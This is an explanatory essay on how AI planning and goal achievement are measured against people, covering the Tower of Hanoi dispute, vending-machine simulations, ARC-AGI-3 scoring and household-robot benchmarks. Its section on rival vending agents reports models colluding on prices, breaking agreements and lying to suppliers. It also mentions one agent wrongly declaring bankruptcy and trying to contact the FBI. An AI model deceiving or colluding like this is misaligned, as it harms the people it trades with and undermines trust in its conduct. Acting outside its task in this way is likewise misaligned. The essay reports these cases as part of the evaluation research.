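No people took part, so this comparison is between two kinds of machine. Few people would solve a 477-block problem without a mistake, but that would test their patience as much as their planning. Blocks problems also don't always need much search. Gemini often took every stack apart, put all the blocks on the table and built the goal from scratch. This method works for any number of blocks and produces a very long plan with hardly any choices in it.

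### The Tower of Hanoi and the length of a plan

The same difficulty lay behind a public dispute in 2025 about a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on one of them. The player moves one disc at a time, may never put a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to transfer the whole stack to another peg. To move *n* discs, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc across, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves M therefore satisfies

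M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023, but the rule for generating the moves stays the same.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had room for more. Putting the solution rule in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

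Lawsen (2025) soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. The main objection was that the test confused reasoning with writing out a long answer. Each move takes about ten tokens to write down, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot write out the full solution to a 13-disc puzzle. Some models stopped partway, saying that the pattern continued and that they would stop there to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs (32,767 moves), several models wrote a correct one nearly every time. Lawsen also noticed that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a boat under certain restrictions, had no solution, and that Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

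The objection about space does not explain failures at eight discs, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen suggested that models give up early because they misjudge how much space they have, but admitted to running few trials. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest towers and the impossible crossings, and pointed out that the errors came early. The first wrong move usually came within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with ten discs, and around move 40 of 255 with eight. A model that had run out of space would have moved correctly until it stopped. They also argued that a program for such a famous puzzle is probably in the training data, so writing one is poor evidence that a model can follow the steps.

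Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether the failures came from a lack of space for long answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. The test covered only one model, with ten attempts at each size, but it is better evidence than either side had offered, and it favours Apple's view that the failures were real.

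It doesn't follow that the failures were failures of planning. A player who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi has nothing left to search for, and only has to apply it hundreds of times without a slip. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that models fail on lengthened versions of simple tasks because of such slips in execution. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a model has an even chance of completing L steps when p^L = 0.5, so

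L = ln 0.5 / ln p

If steps are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% accuracy this rises to 693 steps. A small gain in accuracy therefore allows a much longer run without any improvement in planning. The steps aren't quite independent, because Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when the preceding text contains their earlier mistakes. This effect is weaker in models that reason before answering. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) later reported that a system built on language models had completed a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes over a million steps, without a mistake.

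The River Crossing results show that a puzzle's length can be a poor guide to its difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves on a ten-disc tower, but went wrong after about four on a crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no trouble with 100 pairs and a boat for four, a puzzle that can take 200 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that it struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, which could also help explain Claude's errors. A count of moves doesn't measure how few sequences work or how familiar a puzzle is, and a count of hours, such as METR's time horizon, could miss both too.

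### Running a vending machine

In all these puzzles, the model is given every rule and nothing changes unless it makes a move. A shopkeeper rarely faces a problem as hard as a tightly constrained river crossing, but has to remember what is on order, notice when sales change, and keep making sensible decisions for months. Backlund and Petersson (2025), who run the AI safety company Andon Labs, built a simulation called *Vending-Bench* to test these abilities.

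The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with 12 slots. It looks up products, emails wholesalers, waits a few days for deliveries, restocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Another AI model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula determines what customers buy, based on price, variety, weather, season and day of the week. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine by hand, so the test leaves out the physical side of carrying out a plan. The main agent can read only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and look them up later.

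A run lasts for up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, which includes cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. The human baseline was one person, new to the task, who used the same tools through a chat window for five hours.

That person finished with $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 and o3-mini averaged $906.86, while GPT-4o averaged $335.46, less than it had started with. In their worst runs, Claude ended with $476.00 and o3-mini with $369.05, both less than the person. Comparing worst runs is unfair to the models, because five runs give more chances of a bad result than one. Comparing averages may be unfair to the person, who got through 67 simulated days in the five hours, while the longest o3-mini run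 lasted 222. One person is also too small a sample to show what people in general can do.

Even the ranking of the two best models depends on the measure. Claude made far more money on average, but o3-mini increased its net worth in four of five runs, compared with only three for Claude. An employer with one machine to run might reasonably have preferred o3-mini for that reason.

In its best run, Claude tracked each product's stock and average daily sales, and identified that sales were higher at weekends. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, it treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, and the restocking failed. It then misread the bankruptcy rule, wrote to an executive team that did not exist, and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee was still being charged, it tried to contact the FBI. Other models failed less dramatically. In some runs, o3-mini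 spent long periods waiting for the next day without ordering or restocking anything.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between such breakdowns and the point when the agent's memory fills up and early messages drop out of view. In the 18-day run, the trouble seems to have been a false belief that the agent never went back to check, after which it kept responding to a crisis that did not exist. A puzzle like PlanBench would hardly reveal this weakness, since its prompt contains the correct facts at the outset. PlanBench does have a replanning test, in which a block unexpectedly changes place, but the prompt includes that change, whereas the vending agent has to find out for itself that something has gone wrong.

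Net worth also depends on other skills, though, such as knowing what sells, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. A model could do well at those and only occasionally lose track of what it was doing. *AutoVend* (2026), which extends the idea to several vending sites, makes the related point that a final total reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

### Rivals and real customers

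Models have since improved, and Andon Labs has made the test harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version that lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. Another version puts several agents in competition. In the latest contest, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This can't be compared with the person's $844.05 in the original test, because the person had neither a full year nor any rivals.

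The models made some of their money by deceit. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. It describes the $11,182 as a profit, not a balance. The score accurately measures goal achievement, because the agent's goal was to make money and it did. An employer would want to subtract the cost of any resulting lawsuits. For someone assessing danger, the broken agreements may matter more than the balance. Backlund and Petersson intended the original test partly as a check on whether models can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical disasters.

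Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tested an AI agent in a real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that in the first phase the agent could find suppliers, answer customers' requests, set prices and manage stock, but the shop was not profitable. Its mistakes compounded, and customers exploited its discounts. Customers could not do this in the original simulation, because they were modelled by a formula that responded to prices and could not ask for discounts. An agent might therefore keep its goal in view for a simulated year and still lose money when real customers ask for lower prices.

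The shop did better in its second phase, after Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. They made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the other changes.

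## Reaching goals in unfamiliar environments

An agent that runs a vending business well may fail at a block puzzle. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They propose a measure that covers every environment a computer can simulate. The definition doesn't mention people, so in principle the measure could rank a person, a dog and a chess program on one scale.

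### One sum over all environments

Legg and Hutter turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score. The other terms are:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum runs over every environment that a program can produce.
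- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't matter how the agent earns it.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

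The weights keep the infinite sum finite and make simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter defend this preference for simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

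An agent with a high score may also be of little use in the environment people live in. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed earlier, has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it starts with no knowledge of the Earth. Google's driving system would drive better than AIXI but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

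### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, a reference machine serves as the language, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Machine 1 has a built-in command for drawing mazes, so the maze takes 2 bits and the card game takes 5, which gives them weights of 1/4 and 1/32. Machine 2 has a command for dealing cards instead, so the weights are reversed.

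| | Reward in the maze | Reward in the card game | Υ on machine 1 | Υ on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.209 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/32 = 0.231 on machine 1, well ahead of the other agent. On machine 2, it scores 0.9/32 + 0.2/4 = 0.078 and is well behind, although neither agent has changed.

Changing the machine can alter Kolmogorov complexity by only a limited number of bits, because a fixed-length program can translate from one machine to the other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the choice of machine is therefore fairly harmless for predicting a sequence, where it adds only a limited number of errors. But Legg and Hutter's formula puts complexity in an exponent, so the three-bit difference in the example changes each weight by a factor of eight, and a 100-bit translation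 program could change a weight by a factor of 2^100.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a suitable choice of machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that repeats the same action for ever, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the highest. One proposed remedy is to allow only machines that are easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

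The formula still requires choosing a dimension, because choosing the reference machine amounts to deciding which environments matter. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

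### How fast a system learns

Legg and Hutter's score also does not adjust for what the agent knew beforehand. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made prior knowledge central to his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If one person plays a card game well after an evening and another needs ten years to play it equally well, they have the same skill, but the first has learned more efficiently.

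Chollet argues that a developer can make a system very good at a task by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, but the system can still be helpless when the task changes. He also wants to compare AI with people on tasks that need only the knowledge people start with. This makes the choice of environments explicit, but the measure then applies only to the human range of tasks.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that Chollet's tests, which use one kind of abstract puzzle, may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

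### Games without instructions

The test closest to both definitions is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, made the test and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An agent has to reach goals in many environments, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, and its score depends on how quickly it learns, as in Chollet's.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. ARC Prize tells the AI only that it is playing a game and should win. The player has to find out what the keys do, which objects matter and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

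The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping players, so the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Players still need to understand objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tested whether a single program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leeway for the opening levels.

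ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The public games are also the easier ones, and the scores reported for AI come from a private set.

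### From actions to a score

For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. (The paper's printed formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%.)

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An AI scores 100% if it also takes 20 actions, (20/40)², or 25%, if it takes 40, and 4% if it takes 100. If it takes 18, the formula gives 123%, which the limit reduces to 115%. ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the median number of human actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%, and an unfinished one scores nothing.

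Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1/21 for the first level to 6/21 for the last. An AI that completed only the first level, using twice as many actions as a human, would score about 1.2% for the game. The final score is the average over all the games and cannot go above 100%.

Until April 2026, the baseline was the second-best player's performance on each level. ARC Prize switched to the median because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach. The median still leaves out everyone who failed the level, so a score of 100% means matching a typical successful player on every level, which most of the people tested did not do.

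Forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that this scoring guarantees people a high score, penalizes anything below human performance and hides anything above it. The first complaint seems fair, given the 42%. However, the squaring explains little of the gap at launch, when the best AI scored 0.50%. Agents have to finish within five times the human number of actions, so squaring can shrink a score by a factor of five at most, and without it the best AI would still have scored no more than 2.5%. The headline figure does hide performance above the human level, although ARC Prize publishes action counts separately.

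The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without lowering its score. ARC Prize chose this measure because each action gives the player experience, and it wanted to know how much experience a player needs. But the score doesn't account for experience gained before the game. ARC Prize believes that leading models had already absorbed a lot of material resembling the two earlier versions of the test. In one check, a Gemini model used the right colour names for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt had not said which colour each number stood for. To guard against this, ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. The model would then need fewer actions because of that training, an advantage that Chollet's definition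 would discount.

### From half a percent to saturation

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's shared setup |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | ARC Prize's shared setup |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | ARC Prize's shared setup |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's shared setup |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | With OpenAI's memory features |
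| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was only time to test the model at one setting, so 30.16% may not be its best score. The October and November scores come from an ARC Prize results page that doesn't name the harness. The same page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its run with OpenAI's memory features, so the later scores may come from similar runs and can't be reliably compared with the 62.7%.

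The top scores on the test rose from near zero to near the maximum in about eight months. The test still separates weaker models, since Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.42% in October and a DeepSeek model scored 5.81%.

### One model, two scores

The large gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from a difference in what the model could remember. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write in its replies and loses its hidden reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning from one move to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation so the model can still use them.

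ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort. These are four of them:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 percentage points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and 80 when both run at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra with reasoning off beats the best Standard run by 34 points. That run had no reasoning to preserve, so compaction probably explains much of the gain. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens.

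OpenAI had complained about the shared setup in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning and use compaction. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game, though 8 of the 11 people who tried it had finished the whole game. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

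Running every model on the same software makes sense for ranking models from several companies. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves. In Legg and Hutter's formula, π is whatever picks the actions, so changing the harness makes a different agent. The 62.7% and 99.9% results therefore come from two agents built around the same model. The agent with the better memory beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, using 51.7% fewer actions per level on average.

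An employer would buy the whole system, so they should look at the higher score and the price. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. A person cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for a win. The system was about 20 times as expensive, a much smaller gap than the one between o3 and people on the earlier puzzles.

A harness can also contain human ideas about how to play, in which case the score partly measures the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. Memory features don't affect the score in this way because they contain no advice about the games.

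The *ARC-AGI-3* paper uses the 97.1% to argue that reading the grid isn't what limits models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception, not planning. The Duke result doesn't settle this, because its harness let the model run code on what it had seen, which may have helped it both read the grid and plan. If perception strongly affects scores, a low score is weak evidence of poor planning.

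### What the games leave out

Critics can fairly object that the games contain no physical action, no other people and no long projects. The designers made them turn-based so that reflexes would not matter. Some objects in the games pursue goals, but unlike the customers and rivals in the vending experiments, none bargains, lies or changes its mind. The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes and a 30-minute limit set by ARC Prize.

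The games also involve less goal-setting than ARC Prize's description suggests. ARC Prize lists it as one of four abilities the games test, along with exploring, modelling the environment and planning, but the designer has already decided what counts as winning and the player only has to discover it. Deciding which goals are worth having is a different ability, one that many people would count as part of creativity.

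ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games test basic abilities that real tasks also require. An agent must cope with novelty and ambiguity, plan and adapt in both, but the games leave out the other demands of real tasks. On this view, failure at the games should predict trouble with real tasks, though success at the games doesn't guarantee success there.

The evidence only partly supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 while METR put its time horizon for software tasks at nearly 12 hours. It failed at unfamiliar games but could still do long tasks in a field it knew well. The games may still show how a system would cope in a field it wasn't trained in, but an employer can't use them to predict how well it will do a familiar job.

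ARC Prize is cautious about what a full score means. Semafor reported that, when the test came out, Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After Astra's result, ARC Prize called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that it was AGI. It repeated that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", explaining that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

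OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there" on AGI, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

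## Robots and driverless cars in the physical world

A machine that can work out an unfamiliar computer game in a few minutes may not be able to clear a table, though a person who can do the first can probably do the second. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this difference in 1988. Computers could already do well at checkers and on intelligence tests, he wrote, but it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Roboticists now call this Moravec's paradox. One explanation is that walking and recognising things feel easy to us because our ancestors evolved those skills over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and still takes effort. If so, we can't infer much about how hard a task will be for a machine from how hard it feels to people.

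To find out whether the pattern still holds, researchers have to measure how well AI systems achieve goals in the physical world. The result depends on the range of settings, the time allowed and how much people help. A robot that folds a towel in one laboratory, after an engineer has laid it flat, has achieved much less than one that does the laundry in an unfamiliar home.

In the coffee test, also named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an ordinary home it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and work out how to use the machine. The AGI Society lists the test among older proposals for recognising general intelligence, alongside Turing's imitation game. The outcome is easy to check, and the test could be run in any home. But the usual wording doesn't set a time limit or specify how many homes the robot must manage.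 A developer could also spend years training a robot to make coffee and nothing else, so it might pass without being able to do other household tasks, such as washing the mug.

### A hundred household chores

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) offers a broader test, with 1,000 everyday activities in realistic simulated homes. In its survey, 1,461 people rated activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. The average rating was 5.16.

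The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest, uses part of this collection. The 2026 contest included 100 chores in seven simulated homes. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. Entrants could train their systems on 20,000 demonstrations, 200 for each chore, in which people operated the robot by remote control.

Each chore has a goal made up of conditions that a program can check. The contest's score, as the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains, gives partial credit:

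Q = conditions met / conditions in the goal

If a robot has to put four books in a box and manages three, Q is 0.75. When the goal can be reached in several acceptable ways, the scorer uses the one that best matches what the robot did. The contest also reports how often a system completes the whole chore.

Independent researchers won the first contest. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) reported in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that their system scored 26% across 50 chores. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), lists the later results. Their team, IF1001, came second in 2026. All the scores below come from hidden tests run by the organisers.

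| Team | Year and place | Chores | Average Q | Chores fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 2025, 1st | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star | 2026, 1st | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 2026, 2nd | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 2026, 3rd | 100 | 0.596 | 39.6% |

The new chores don't seem to explain the improvement. On the 50 chores from 2025, IF1001's system scored 0.588 in the team's own tests, more than twice the earlier winning score, despite a tighter time limit.

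The two scores in the table suit different purposes. The 2026 winner's failed runs still met about 39% of the conditions on average, since (0.683 − 0.482) / (1 − 0.482) = 0.39. Partial credit helps engineers see which systems are getting closer to completing the task. An employer would care more about the 48.2% success rate, because a person still has to finish or throw away a half-cooked meal.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge has no measured human success rate. People take part only as demonstrators, and the 2025 *call for participation* praised the supplier of the recordings for near-optimal data and strict quality checks. The demonstrations therefore show what a practised operator can do with the robot, not how often an ordinary person would succeed. They also determine the time limit, which in 2026 was one and a half times the average demonstration length for each chore. Across all chores, demonstrations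 averaged just under six minutes.

That limit counts only simulated time. Rule updates from the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allow up to one second of real time for each step of the simulation, which represents a thirtieth of a second. The simulated home can therefore run 30 times slower than a real one while the AI decides what to do. On the longest chore, a system could take almost 11 hours to complete about 22 minutes of simulated activity.

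The range of settings is also narrower than it looks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a new entry from largely the same team that won in 2025. The system's score on a chore that involves cooking bacon from the fridge fell from 0.757 to zero. In seven of the ten test runs, the tray was on a lower shelf, about 41 cm below its position in every training demonstration. A person who had cooked the bacon 199 times would look there too. The team thinks the tray's lower position contributed to the failure, although the other three runs also scored zero.

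Results also vary widely from one attempt to the next. He and colleagues averaged 40.9% full success in their own tests. When they picked the best result for each starting arrangement from all their past evaluations, the figure rose to 79.5%. Some of those results came from different versions of the system, so chance doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap still shows how much a developer could gain by choosing which runs to report. The contest prevents this by allowing only one run per arrangement.

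Tests on real robots are smaller. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covers 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, including food preparation and tool use. With 20 trials per task, the group's system succeeded 57.92% of the time, compared with 26.67% for π0.5, a widely used robot model. The group also had a robot make pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes. This falls short of Wozniak's test, because the robot did not have to search an unfamiliar house for the coffee.

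The group tested its own system, so the results warrant some caution. The full system scored 0.641 in the group's simulated tests on BEHAVIOR's public test runs, while an entry under the same name scored 0.498 in the organisers' hidden tests, though the two versions may differ. He and colleagues' scores were much closer, at 0.613 in their own tests and 0.615 officially.

### The mind or the hands

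When a robot fails to put a cup on a shelf, it may have chosen the wrong shelf, or it may have chosen correctly and dropped the cup. Comparing its overall performance with a person's doesn't separate these failures, because the person differs from the robot in both mind and hands. A comparison intended to measure planning could end up measuring how well grippers and fingers hold objects.

One control is to have a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person succeeds where the AI failed, the robot's body is good enough for the job and the fault lies somewhere in how the AI operates it. BEHAVIOR's demonstrations provide this control for all 100 chores. But the person supplies both the plan and the quick corrections of aim and grip, so the control doesn't separate good decisions from skilled movement.

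A second control restricts the person to the AI's interface, so that they see only what the AI sees and can give only the commands it can give. If people fail, the interface probably lacks something the task requires. If they succeed, the AI had the information and commands it needed but used them badly.

Larchenko and colleagues watched recordings of ten chores to find out why their robots failed. Poor dexterity, such as inaccurate grasping, caused about half of their 2026 system's failures in those runs. Doing things in the wrong order caused far fewer, and had fallen by about half since 2025. Dexterity hadn't improved by this count, perhaps because more runs now lasted long enough to reach the difficult grasps. Human operators had completed the same chores with the same grippers, so "dexterity" here must mean the learned skill of moving the grippers.

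The team then had GPT-6 Astra control the same robot on 14 chores instead of the learned policy, which turns camera images directly into movements. Astra looked at images, measured positions and issued one goal at a time, such as where to put a gripper. A conventional controller worked out the joint movements. Astra averaged a Q of 0.639 on these chores, compared with 0.108 for the learned policy.

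This is strong evidence that the robot's body was not what stopped the learned policy. It is weaker evidence about the mind alone, because Astra also had the controller and exact distances from depth images. The team chose the 14 chores partly because Astra had done better on them in trials, and the scores come from the team itself. Astra had practised on other versions of the chores, with human demonstrations to study, and the simulation paused whenever Astra was thinking. A typical run took 17 times longer than real time and cost tens of dollars.

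The interface between the model and the robot arms greatly affected performance. In an early version, Astra estimated positions from the picture and missed objects by centimetres. Measuring positions from depth images fixed this. In another early version, it sent short bursts of movement and then couldn't determine what had happened. Larchenko and colleagues found that improving these tools helped more than rewording the instructions. Anyone who had tested only the first version would have blamed the model or the arms for failures caused by the interface.

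He and colleagues describe another group's test in which Astra attempted all 100 chores, once each, and completed 37%. Including every chore avoids the problem of testing only selected ones. With 100 attempts, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the result is compatible with the 41.2% scored by the second-placed specialist system. But preparation and testing took more than 400 minutes per chore on average. A general-purpose model can apparently make up for a lack of physical practice by thinking, if the task allows enough time. Astra still had difficulty with pouring and other quick movements, which is roughly what Moravec's paradox would predict.

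The coffee experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong is a clearer example on real hardware. After the robot had failed to handle the paper filter, the basic policy completed one of the two filter-handling steps in 14 of 100 retries and the other in 8. With an added component that accounted for what the robot had just done, the figures rose to 94 and 82. The arms and the underlying policy were the same. The gripper was therefore capable of both steps, and most of the failed retries came from repeating an ineffective movement.

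### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, which created the simulated vending machine and was a partner in Project Vend, based a robot test called *Butter-Bench* on the second control (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). The test used a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The robot's own software made a map and avoided obstacles. The language model chose from a short list of commands, such as driving a given distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on the map, waiting and sending a message. Because the robot needs so little skill to move, its failures should mostly reflect the model's judgement.

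Three people used a web page to direct the same robot with the same commands. They didn't know the tasks or the layout of the building in advance. Six models each attempted every task five times.

| Task | Best model on the task | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
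| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole errand within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

The people averaged 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model, averaged 40%, or 12 successes in 30 attempts. With so few attempts, its true rate could be from about 25% to 58%, but even the top of that range is far below the human score. Using the best model for each task would have raised the average to only 50%.

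Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on the route to the kitchen, but Sharrock and colleagues put this down to luck. The models kept picking points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls, and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after repeated failures. The human score for waiting is uncertain, since the paper gives it as 67% in one place and 50% in another. Whichever is right, people also found the task hard with these commands, so the failures on it were not all due to the models' abilities. Sharrock and colleagues accept that their messaging system was partly responsible.

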